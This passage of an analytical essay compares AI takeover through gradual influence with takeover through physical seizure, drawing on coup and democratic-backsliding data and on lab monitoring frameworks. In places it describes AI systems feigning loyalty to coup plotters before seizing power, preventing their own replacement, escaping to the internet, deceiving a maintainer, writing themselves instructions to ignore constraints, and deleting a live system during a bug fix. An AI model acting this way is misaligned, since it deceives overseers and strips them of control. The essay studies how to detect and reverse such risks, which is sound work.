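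In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used feedback about GPT-4o's warmth to improve its newer models. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

The 0.1% figure may understate how attached people were, since only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

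The episode shows that users' attachment to an AI model can lead a company to reverse its decision to withdraw it, even when the model has made no known attempt to stay in use. It also shows that attachment can be overcome, because the company withdrew the model again six months after the first withdrawal, giving users notice and a choice of newer models meant to be similar.

OpenAI could have ignored the protests and retired GPT-4o in August, but it had a commercial reason to please its subscribers and no emergency to justify upsetting them. The protests aren't evidence that GPT-4o had manipulated its users, because people often object when a company removes a product they like. Most of those users could also switch to another assistant, whereas a government withdrawing all assistants of a certain kind would have no such replacement to offer.

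Practical dependence may be harder to undo than affection. If a tax office has dismissed the staff who could assess returns without AI, it can't switch the AI off until it has trained replacements, even if everyone there wants to. Training them could take years, and until then the office would have to keep using a system it distrusted.

### Comparing the two routes

| What people have to undo | What it takes | Time | How complete the result is | Who has to agree |
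|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intrusion into one company | Cutting off access and rebuilding machines | Days to weeks | Good, if investigators find every way in | Mainly the company |
| An AI system that has spread worldwide | Network shutdowns, AI tools or a nuclear pulse | Perhaps a year to contain; possibly decades to find every copy | Doubtful | Many governments and network operators |
| The effect of one persuasive conversation | Often only time | Months | Most of a political effect fades | Nobody |
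| Beliefs formed over decades | New institutions, open debate and new generations | 20 to 40 years, or a lifetime | Partial | Enough citizens to change policy |
| Attachment to one model | Notice and a substitute | Six months for GPT-4o | The model can go even if the attachment remains | The provider, under pressure from users |
| Dependence on AI in essential services | Trained staff and other ways to do the work | Probably years | Good, if people can relearn the work | Governments, employers and voters |

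Takeover by influence and takeover by physical seizure both become much harder to undo as they advance, so how hard they are to undo depends at least as much on the stage as on the route. A company can deal with one intrusion by itself, and the effect of one conversation fades without help. There is no quick and safe remedy for a worldwide AI system or for a population's decades of reliance on AI.

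Undoing a worldwide seizure could do enormous harm within days, because people would have to damage networks and power supplies that they also need. Undoing long-term influence does less harm at any one time, but the work goes on for decades, and later governments can abandon it.

The number of people who have to agree depends on the remedy. A US president could order an electromagnetic pulse without anyone else's agreement, though other nuclear states might launch their own weapons in response. Disconnecting the world's main internet exchanges would require cooperation from many countries.

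Undoing influence usually requires less international agreement than undoing a physical seizure, since one country can change its own schools, laws and AI suppliers. But to do so, it needs the agreement of the people the AI system has influenced. After a seizure, most people at least want their machines back, so their governments start with a shared goal.

### Damage that nobody can repair

One objection is that a physical takeover is clearly less reversible than influence, because people can revise a belief without destroying anything, but nobody can bring back those who died because a hospital lost power. The conspiracy experiments support this objection, since people gave up part of a firmly held belief after talking with an AI for a few minutes. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that such conversations also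 work against a centuries-old prejudice.

If a physical takeover and a takeover through influence lasted equally long and people eventually ended both, the physical one would usually have done more damage. It is more likely to kill people and wreck infrastructure directly, and the attempt to end it may do the same. Influence can also lead to deaths, for example if a captured government follows its AI adviser into a war, but a society could spend years under such influence without suffering that kind of harm.

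The objection is less convincing when applied to whether people can regain control. Costello and colleagues had already decided to have a model argue against conspiracy theories, wrote its instructions and recruited willing participants. After epistemic capture, the officials who would have to order a correction might themselves hold the beliefs that needed correcting. The method also worked better on people who trusted AI more. It still had some effect on those with little trust, but a society that had just discovered AI manipulation might refuse to try it.

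Persuasive AI would also help people who wanted to spread errors. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants thought the persuader had lied. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

A government that used persuasive AI to free its citizens from an earlier AI system's influence would be running its own influence campaign, and citizens would find it hard to tell whether the new campaign was more honest than the old one. Schools, competing newspapers and open debate give people more chances to check what they hear, but the German studies suggest that these can take decades to work.

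## Evidence from coups and from the gradual erosion of democracy

No AI takeover has happened, but people have seized power from one another hundreds of times. In a coup, soldiers or officials overthrow a government within days and openly break the law. Democratic erosion is slower and often lawful. An elected leader replaces judges, takes over the state broadcaster and rewrites the election rules until voters can no longer easily remove him. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) called this "executive aggrandizement". V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, finds that democracies now often decline this way.

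Coups resemble a physical takeover by AI, and the gradual erosion of democracy resembles a takeover by influence. The analogy is loose, but the historical record can help test whether a slow, lawful loss of control is harder to reverse than an abrupt one, and whether people fail to stop the slow kind because they don't notice it.

### How often coups succeed

The most widely cited list of coups includes only illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove a country's leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. The success rate has hardly changed since. A later count from the same data has 491 attempts, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2024 at 245.

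These totals are provisional. Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions. In August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger and planned to record its outcome within a week.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois uses broader definitions. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% excluding conspiracies and 41% including them. The true rate for all plots may be lower still, because nobody can count those abandoned in secret.

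It is much less clear how often countries later undo a successful coup, because Powell and Thyne's measure of success covers only the first week. According to Wikipedia's *Coup d'état*, coups since the Cold War have led to democracy more often than earlier ones did, but most still prolong authoritarian rule.

Argentina shows how much recoveries can vary within one country. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) traces its history on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how free elections, speech and political organisation are. A coup in 1962 lowered Argentina's score from 0.49 to 0.27, but by 1964 it had risen to 0.51. After another coup in 1966, the score fell to 0.1 and did not recover until 1974. Two years later the army seized power again and set up the most repressive of Argentina's dictatorships.

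### How often countries reverse a decline

Nord and colleagues study autocratization, a substantial and sustained decline in democracy. They count a decline if the democracy index falls by at least 0.10 in total. They count a turnaround if a substantial recovery begins within five years of the decline's end.

Between 1900 and 2022, 98 of 204 finished declines in democracy (48%) became turnarounds. Since 1994 the share has been about 70%. The published version of the study (2025), with data to 2023, puts these figures at 52% and 73%. In the average turnaround, the decline lasted 2.9 years. The country then spent 2.4 years at the bottom and 3.7 years recovering, which together took about twice as long as the decline.

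The 48% covers coups and wartime occupations, such as Germany's occupation of Denmark, as well as gradual erosion, so it isn't a reversal rate for gradual erosion alone. Nord and colleagues expect gradual dismantling to take longer to undo than a short coup. A court that soldiers suspend for a year can reopen with most of its staff and knowledge, but a court loses much of both when a ruling party spends years filling it with loyalists. The researchers don't test this expectation directly. The seven countries that recovered only partly did have longer declines, averaging 5.6 years, but seven cases are few and some began with coups.

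Some of the remaining 52% were also temporary. Chile under Pinochet counts as a durable dictatorship, yet it returned to democracy after 17 years. Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 doesn't count as part of a turnaround because it began six years after the decline ended, and the rule allows only five.

#### When the decline begins in a democracy

More than half of the turnarounds began in countries that were already autocracies. A V-Dem policy brief from January 2025 covered only the 99 declines that began in democracies. About 80% of them led to a breakdown, meaning the country stopped being a democracy, and 46% ended in a recovery after the breakdown.

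*Why Democracies Survive* (2022) is more optimistic, concluding from evidence from 1920 to 2019 that democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down, especially in rich countries. The two analyses probably define backsliding and breakdown differently. V-Dem's 0.10 threshold, for example, leaves out leaders who did only minor damage before losing power.

V-Dem also reports that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. In successful recoveries, the decline lasted about four years on average. This is the strongest evidence in the record that slow takeovers are hard to reverse. But the leaders may explain part of the pattern, because one skilled or popular enough to erode democracy for ten years would probably have been hard to remove in the third year too.

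Hungary is now a test of the ten-year limit. Viktor Orbán, whose government the European Union had accused of subverting democratic norms, lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power (Geo News, *Magyar ends Trump-backed Orban's 16-year rule in major Hungary election upset*, 2026). According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by democracy campaigners, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats (71%), enough to change the constitution. The electoral rules Orbán left behind favoured the largest party so strongly that they gave his opponents the means to undo his system. With a proportional share of the seats, Tisza could have governed but not changed the constitution alone.

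Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, considers undoing the damage harder than winning the election. It will take years to see whether Hungary regains its earlier level of democracy, so the ten-year pattern may still hold. But the election showed that voters could still remove a leader long after V-Dem would have expected them to have almost no chance of doing so.

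#### How long recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, asked whether countries that returned to democracy kept that level for five years, meaning their index fell by no more than 0.05. Most did before 1994, but nearly 90% have not since then. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's case counts don't quite agree, but by any of its counts only Mali and Malawi have passed since 1994. Both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

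A fall of 0.05 can be fairly small, so some of the countries that failed this test may still be democracies. But the reasons Bianchi and colleagues give for the failures are worrying. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the Constitutional Tribunal it had filled with loyalists obstructed the new government's attempts to free the public media from political control. Replacing such judges lawfully takes time, and a new government that breaks the law to do it faster weakens the rules it wants to restore.

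Reformers who win office may also decide to keep the powers they inherit. Maithripala Sirisena became president of Sri Lanka in 2015 after promising to limit the presidency. Three years later he dismissed the prime minister and tried to give the post to the strongman he had defeated.

A society that switched off a manipulative AI adviser could face both problems. Officials the adviser had recommended would still hold their posts, and the politicians who had campaigned against it might find a version loyal to themselves useful.

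### Why the rates are not comparable

| Source | What it counts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Overt coup attempts since 1950 | Plotters hold power for seven days | About half succeed |
| Nord and colleagues | Declines of at least 0.10, whatever the cause | A substantial recovery begins within five years | 48% pass |
| V-Dem | The same kind of decline, if it began in a democracy | The country recovers after a breakdown | 46% pass |
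| Bianchi and colleagues | Returns to democracy since 1994 | The index falls by no more than 0.05 in five years | About one in ten pass |

About half of coups fail and about half of declines in democracy turn around. These rates don't show that the two are equally reversible, because a failed coup never gained lasting control, while a turnaround begins only after a country has lost a good deal of democracy. The two samples also overlap, since many successful coups appear in V-Dem's data as declines.

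The coup data include failed attempts, but the data on declines leave out leaders who tried to erode democracy and were stopped, by judges or voters for example, before reaching the 0.10 threshold. The number of these early failures is unknown. If there were one for every decline V-Dem counted in a democracy, breakdown would follow 40% of attempts instead of 80%, and erosion would appear to succeed less often than coups.

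Data on coups and on democratic erosion can't show which route is easier to detect, because both leave out takeovers that nobody noticed. Powell and Thyne include a coup only if it is overt, and V-Dem relies on experts noticing that a country has become less democratic.

### A model of voters who let it happen

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, use a mathematical model to ask why people don't stop a leader in time when he gradually takes away their power to remove him. They find that he keeps going if citizens like him so much that they knowingly consent, or if citizens oppose him whatever he does, so that he can stay in office only by eroding democracy. In a 2021 preprint, they call these conditions "populism" and "polarization".

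A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. A leader can take steps that make him harder to remove, such as putting allies in charge of counting votes, and voters see every step. If most people vote against him, he loses office with a probability of 90% before the first step and 70% after it. If most people vote for him, he keeps office with a probability of 90% before the step and 95% after it. Whether the step helps him depends on how voters respond:

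| How most people vote | Chance he keeps office without the step | Chance he keeps office with the step |
|---|---|---|
| For him only if he respects the rules | 90% | 30% |
| For him either way | 90% | 95% |
| Against him either way | 10% | 30% |

Only voters who make their support conditional can deter him, because the step then lowers his chance of staying in office by 60 points. The step raises that chance by five points if voters are loyal supporters, and by 20 if they are committed opponents, who would vote against him anyway and so have no further way to punish him.

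Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safe when citizens find the opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive. They add that citizens must allow more appealing leaders some security in office. In the example, voters give a leader who shows restraint a 90% chance of staying in power, so the leader has something to lose.

Opposition comes too late when a leader's loyal supporters change their minds after several steps. Suppose each further step lowers their chance of removing him by another 20 points. After four steps, he ruins the economy and they turn against him, but they now have only a 10% chance of voting him out. They knew about every step but didn't expect to need the power they were giving up.

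The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that runs public services well. Citizens might knowingly let officials dismiss the staff who could replace it, and realise how much they had lost only after its behaviour changed. However, an AI system causing unintended drift would not respond to the threat of losing office, so voters could not deter it by making their support conditional. They would have to put pressure on the officials and companies that deploy it.

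Grillo et al. review formal theories of backsliding and place this model among those in which citizens are the main constraint on the leader. In other theories they list, the constraint comes from other institutions. A court could therefore stop a leader whom voters were willing to tolerate, unless he had already replaced its judges.

### Noticing erosion and accepting it

El Salvador is a real case that resembles knowing consent. President Nayib Bukele declared a state of emergency in 2022 and imprisoned alleged gang members without due process. About 2% of the population is in prison, and he has openly encroached on the legislature and the courts. But Bianchi and colleagues report that his approval has stayed above 80% since he took office. He has called himself "the coolest dictator in the world", so his supporters almost certainly know that he is accused of being a dictator.

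Some people may be afraid to criticise Bukele to a pollster, and others may not regard his measures as an attack on democracy. But many Salvadorans had lived in fear of the gangs and seem willing to accept his measures in exchange for safety. Better monitoring would not change their minds, because they already know what he is doing but lack the will to stop him.

Gradual steps can still hamper people who want to resist. Haggard and Kaufman, in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, draw on sixteen cases and conclude that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". Disorientation is partly a failure of detection, since people can't tell how serious a step is. Division can keep opposition parties from acting together even when they have seen the same abuses. For example, one party may want to boycott an election while another wants to contest it.

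A leader can also make an abuse look mild by threatening a worse one. If he talks of closing a court and then only adds a few friendly judges, some voters will feel relieved because they are comparing his conduct with what they feared instead of with how he behaved two years earlier.

The political record therefore weakens the claim that gradual takeovers succeed because nobody notices them. Journalists and opposition parties often see erosion early and say so publicly. But they can compare a new law with the old constitution, and they know which leader to blame. People facing epistemic capture might lack these advantages. If politicians slowly came to rely on AI advice, there might be no such document to consult and nobody to vote out.

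### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Human rulers depend on other people and fall if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, find that soldiers, some of them low-ranking, lead most coups. These leaders need other soldiers to obey them, or at least to stay in their barracks. Rulers who erode democracy need officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going.

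Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. It describes three ways a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would then build the same loyalty into the next generation. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military robots.

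Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective if AI systems could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even use them to replace the allies who had helped him. He might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the government will put his directives first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. The press objects and officials resign, but the courts, under pressure, let him proceed. This lawful erosion of democracy gives him the means for a later coup. Everyone can see it happening, and the resignations may help him because he can fill the empty posts with AI.

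Forethought's report assumes AI systems far more capable than those available when it was published. It is mainly about people who misuse AI, but an AI system that seized power for itself would benefit from the same change. The report says AI systems might help a coup succeed while only pretending to share the plotters' aims, and then take power themselves. Lee expects robots good enough to replace soldiers and workers to take decades. If so, an AI system would need people until then.

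Age also limits human rulers, because a dictator eventually weakens or dies, and his successors may fight one another or make concessions. Forethought expects that a ruler could use advanced AI to pursue his goals indefinitely. AI systems don't age, but companies currently replace their models every few months, and a new model may not share the aims of the old one. An AI system could pursue its aims indefinitely only if it could prevent its replacement or pass those aims on to later models.

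Human leaders who erode democracy usually also leave rivals who want power and think for themselves. Magyar, a former supporter of Orbán's party, campaigned in more than 700 towns and villages. After epistemic capture, opposition parties might still exist and compete hard, but their leaders could rely on the same AI systems as the government. Changing the government would then leave the AI systems' influence in place. In that case, the high rate of turnarounds since 1994 would give little reason to expect a recovery, because so many of those turnarounds depended on people the ruler did not control.

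Other differences make erosion look harder to reverse than persuasion alone. Leaders such as Orbán also used new laws, appointments and public money, which make up much of what Magyar has to undo. Persuasion by itself may achieve less. *Breaking the Spell* judges that Orbán's AI-generated campaign material failed to persuade voters, but its authors are campaigners who welcomed his defeat. Propaganda from a party is also easier to distrust than advice from one's own assistant. An AI adviser that had changed many opinions but no laws or appointments might be easier to remove than a leader who had spent ten years appointing allies to the courts.

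## Where monitoring should focus

Even if gradual influence is harder to notice than an intrusion, monitoring it more closely may be a poor use of governments' and companies' money. Monitoring helps only if it finds takeovers that people would otherwise have missed, finds them in time, and leads someone to stop them.

### What extra monitoring is worth

For either route, the value of extra monitoring is roughly

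value = P × G × R

P is the probability that AI systems begin a takeover by a given route. G is how much the extra monitoring raises the chance that people notice the takeover before the point of no return. R is the chance that they then regain control. The product of the three is the probability that the extra monitoring prevents a lasting takeover. All the values below are invented.

| Route | P | G | R | Value |
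|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| Influence, if reversal is unlikely | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.0015 |
| Influence, if reversal is more likely | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0045 |

Influence monitoring improves detection three times as much as physical monitoring does, but its value also depends on the chance of reversing a takeover by influence once it is detected. If that chance is 10%, influence monitoring is worth half as much as physical monitoring. At 20% the two are worth the same, and at 30% influence monitoring is worth one and a half times as much.

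The difficulty of noticing influence affects only G, and doesn't determine it alone. When people miss most influence, detection has plenty of room to improve, but whatever hides the influence from them may also hide it from the monitor. If a new survey raised the chance of timely detection from 5% to 7%, G would be 0.02, and influence monitoring would be worth a tenth as much as physical monitoring, even with a 30% chance of reversal.

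The formula leaves out cost. A survey may be much cheaper than a round-the-clock security team. If influence monitoring cost a quarter as much, it would prevent twice as many takeovers per pound even with a 10% chance of reversal. The formula also treats all takeovers as equally bad, which understates the value of physical monitoring if physical takeovers kill more people.

Nobody knows the real values. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers. The researchers disagreed widely about where AI persuasion most threatens human control, largely because they disagreed about how well it works in different settings.

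Even so, the formula shows that raising R can be as useful as raising G. For example, keeping enough trained staff to run a tax office without AI makes any later detection more useful, although it doesn't help detect anything.

### What companies and governments watch now

OpenAI watches hacking much more closely than persuasion. In late 2023, it tracked four categories of severe risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, which don't include persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also listed less-developed risks to research, such as models that deliberately underperform, but did not name persuasion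 among that list's current priorities.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Slow influence could qualify as irreversible, but the requirement that it be measurable is a bigger obstacle. A company that tracks only what it can already measure has less reason to develop the missing measurements. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

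The Model Spec has since become more relevant to influence. In October 2026, OpenAI made human agency one of its five core values, so models should help users make their own decisions. By OpenAI's own account, current models don't yet fully reflect the new version (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). Testers can check models against a rule like this, but no score on such a test would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI does have such a trigger for hacking ability. *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for that ability and therefore required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the whole framework after Astra came close to that threshold.

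Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025 by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still calls this threshold exploratory. Google classes manipulation as misuse, so the threshold is about people who use a model to manipulate others. A model that manipulated people for its own ends would fit better under a separate level for stealth, and drift that nobody intends doesn't seem to fit under any level.

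Google argues against very costly security for manipulative models because their harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. This is almost the opposite of the argument that influence needs more monitoring because it is gradual. Slower harm does leave more time to respond, but people can use that time only if they know something is wrong. The disagreement has had little effect on security so far, because Google recommends the same level for manipulation as for hacking.

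Google DeepMind tests how its models manipulate people. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI model or a comparison group without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again (Google DeepMind, 2026). They measure both how well a model manipulates and how often it tries. This method can identify a persuasive model before release, but it can't measure the effect of years of use. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, welcomes several changes but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

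The European Union comes closest to giving the two routes equal attention. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU's Code of Practice, providers of the most advanced AI models must always assess four risks: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists speed and difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, so a slow danger can count if it would be hard to undo.

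The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises its commitments, which include monitoring models after release and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Both should work better against hacking than against gradual influence, because an intrusion is an incident that a company can report, whereas an assistant that moves opinion by half a point a year may never cause one. The Code's word "strategic" could also exclude gradual drift in opinion, although companies still have to look for other risks to democratic processes.

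The British government's AISI tests both hacking and persuasion. Its researchers took part in the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. After an agent in one of its hacking exercises tried to deceive a software maintainer, AISI built a test for that behaviour with simulated internet access. Levy and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive people. AISI's test covers deception used to break into systems, where influence and hacking overlap, but it does not cover an assistant whose answers seem honest but all lean the same way.

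### Four ways to watch for influence

A provider can have an AI model read conversations in bulk and report only totals, as *Who's in Charge?* did. This could catch an assistant that began to flatter its users after an update, or a rise in the number of users who describe delusions. It would miss what people do after they close the app, and all conversations with models that run on people's own computers.

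Outsiders can do something similar with conversations that users choose to publish. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting loss of control from public sources. In *Signals in the Noise*, they rate this method high for feasibility and value. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. The method is better for detecting misbehaving agents than persuasion, because people publish conversations that seem strange to them, and successful persuasion usually doesn't seem strange.

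Surveys that question the same people over several years could detect a slow shift across a population, even if several companies' assistants contributed to it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that such long-term studies might reveal a gradual loss of human control in the armed forces, which people might otherwise notice only after they had given up authority.

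People who use little AI can serve as a comparison group, but they differ from heavy users in many ways, so researchers should compare changes in opinion instead of levels. If support for a policy rose from 40% to 48% among heavy users and from 50% to 53% among light users, heavy users moved 5 points further. This gap measures the AI assistant's effect only if both groups would otherwise have moved equally. It will understate the effect if light users pick up the same opinions from friends who use the assistant. Surveys also need large samples, and they are nearly useless for detecting influence on small groups. If an AI adviser had captured 34 members of a parliament, a poll of 10,000 voters would not detect it.

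Outside access to companies' data would help explain what surveys can't. When OpenAI disclosed six cases of concerning model behaviour in September 2026, it said decisions about AI should draw on evidence "that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) quotes an analyst who called this a step in the right direction but noted that the process remains internal and voluntary. The cases NPR describes involved models breaking rules, such as one that wrote itself instructions to ignore its normal constraints. An auditor interested in influence would need different data, such as how an assistant's answers on taxes changed with each update.

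Auditors with access could catch a company that quietly changed which political positions its model favours. They would still miss privately run models and anything they didn't think to ask for. Social media platforms' commitments under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation have been open to audit since July 2025, according to disinfocode.eu. But those commitments apply to large platforms and search engines that have signed up, and people increasingly get political information from private conversations with AI assistants.

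Some auditing needs no special access. Anyone can ask every new version of an assistant the same thousand questions and keep the answers as a baseline for later versions. The test fails if the assistant recognises it, or if it gives long-time users different answers.

Finally, governments could record which people and which AI systems advised on each major decision. An investigator could then discover that six apparently independent reports all came from one model. Investigators could also use the records to track how often officials reject an AI system's recommendation, and whether that rate is falling. Bollinger and colleagues argue that detecting this kind of loss of control requires watching how people respond to an agent rather than what the agent does. As an agent proves useful, its operators check it less and give it more authority than they intended.

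Such records would miss a minister who consults an AI assistant on his own phone the night before a vote. They could also become a formality if officials list every tool they used, because a tool that wrote the policy would be listed among others that only corrected spelling.

### How monitoring for intrusions compares

Monitoring for intrusions is much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. OpenAI can now halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

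These are OpenAI's own figures, but even if the true delays were ten times as long, they would be hours, whereas a survey might need years to show a trend. According to Constantin, the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing.

Unauthorised internet access can be detected quickly, partly because a model has either reached the internet or it hasn't. Many models also write down what they intend to do, which helps monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests of how reliably monitors can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Written reasoning is less help when an assistant slightly favours one side without planning to, because it has no intention to write down.

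Computing records are similarly useful for detecting intrusions. Bollinger and colleagues expect advanced agents to send each step of their reasoning through a small number of cloud providers, so they consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look for an agent operating without permission. This check would miss an agent running entirely on its own hardware, as well as an assistant that persuades its users, because that assistant's traffic looks like any other assistant's. Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory because nobody has yet been able to test them on a confirmed loss of control.

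Given these advantages, moving money from intrusion monitoring to surveys would be hard to justify. It makes more sense to look for signs of influence that are as definite as an unauthorised login.

### Watching the decisions that hand over authority

An AI system that has persuaded people usually still needs them to act for it. Someone has to give an agent access to a bank account, let a weapon fire without human approval, or pass a law that makes an AI system's ruling final. Organisations normally record these decisions, even if nobody recorded the conversations that led to them.

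| Decision | Where to find it | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Access settings and their change logs | An agent gains the right to approve its own requests |
| Budgets | Procurement and staffing records | An office dismisses the last people who can do the work without AI |
| Weapons | Contracts and rules of engagement | A weapon may fire without a person's approval |
| Laws | Bills, decrees and regulations | An AI system's ruling becomes binding, with no appeal |

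A reviewer of these decisions doesn't have to prove that an AI system persuaded anyone. If a ministry proposes letting an agent approve its own requests, the proposal is dangerous whether it came from the agent, a lobbyist or an overworked engineer. Judging the proposal itself avoids the hardest problem in attributing influence, which is working out what people would have done without it. This approach works equally well whether AI systems gain control through a deliberate scheme or through gradual, unplanned changes.

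Reviews can also make reversal more likely, because blocking a handover before it takes effect is far easier than undoing it once the staff have left. A parliament could also make each handover expire after two years unless members vote to renew it, so that inaction would return authority to people.

The same approach would help with agents that cause harm without anyone persuading them to. According to Bollinger and colleagues, Amazon's cloud computing company gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. It could do this only because it already had the necessary access, which a review of its permissions might have revealed beforehand.

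Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings high for feasibility but only medium for detection value. That seems about right, because an invoice for a tool that sorts a ministry's letters can look much like an invoice for one that decides which letters deserve an answer. Records of decisions about weapons are often secret, so only reviewers with security clearance could check them.

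Many small handovers can also add up to a large loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that reasonable individual decisions may together weaken the institutions through which people challenge AI systems or change the systems' goals. In an invented example, if each of 50 decisions left people with 98% of the control they had before it, they would end up with about 36%. Reviewers therefore need to keep a running record of all handovers as well as judge each one. They would still have to guess how many are too many, because nobody has found the threshold.

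People may also lose control without any formal handover. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how AI systems can in effect make decisions by structuring the choices people see, while people formally keep the final say. A judge might sign every ruling but always pick from three drafts an AI system wrote. No permission or law would change, so only a record of who drafted the rulings would reveal the AI system's influence.

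### Cultural change that nobody decides

Cultural change is the hardest case for this approach. Over fifteen years, for example, most people might start asking an assistant instead of friends or parents whether to marry, have children or move abroad. If the assistants gave similar advice, people's ideas of a good life could slowly converge. A list of handovers would stay empty because nobody would have signed a contract or passed a law.

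A takeover through influence would leave some small records. People have to change a setting to let an assistant read their email or spend their money, and the provider knows how many have done so. These totals could show how much everyday authority people have handed over, but not how their values have changed.

Monitoring institutional records could miss a takeover that works through culture, or catch it very late. Culture may matter for a takeover only if it eventually affects who controls important decisions, and those decisions pass through institutions that keep records. For example, a society that had grown used to following AI advice would still have to change its laws before an AI system could formally govern it. But by then, the people reviewing the change might share the new habits and see nothing to object to. The society might also follow the advice without ever changing its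 laws.

Watching handovers would catch some effects of cultural change late and miss others. Long-running surveys are better suited to tracking cultural change because they record what people say they value. The earliest answers are the most important because nobody can collect them later.

### Objections to monitoring beliefs

The most serious objection is that monitoring influence can become surveillance of opinion. A government that can see which towns are turning against it could use the information to target propaganda or punish its critics. People who know someone may read their conversations might also stop asking about politics or an embarrassing illness. Publishing only totals for large groups reduces the danger, but somebody still has to process the original conversations.

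Some of these methods are more intrusive than others. People can refuse to answer a survey, and reviews of handovers examine what officials do in office, which the public already has some right to know. Bulk analysis of private conversations is the hardest to defend, especially if a government does it.

People will also disagree about which influence is undue. The EU defines manipulation in terms of distortion, which assumes someone knows what people would have believed without it. A governing party that is losing support would be tempted to blame distortion. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by reporting, for example, that heavy users moved 5 points further than light users, without judging whether this is bad. Somebody would still have to decide whether to act. Rules about conduct are easier to agree on than rules about beliefs, because most people would probably accept that an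 assistant shouldn't lie or hide a sponsor, whatever they think about rent control.

False alarms could make any of these systems useless. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 major decisions a year, and an AI system has improperly shaped one of them. If the monitor catches such cases 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the other decisions, it will raise about 51 alarms a year, about 50 of them false. After dismissing dozens of false alarms, officials may also dismiss the real one.

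A second check of the flagged decisions would leave about three alarms a year, each with about a one in four chance of being real, if it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent. But the two checks together would miss the real case 19% of the time, compared with 10% for the first check alone.

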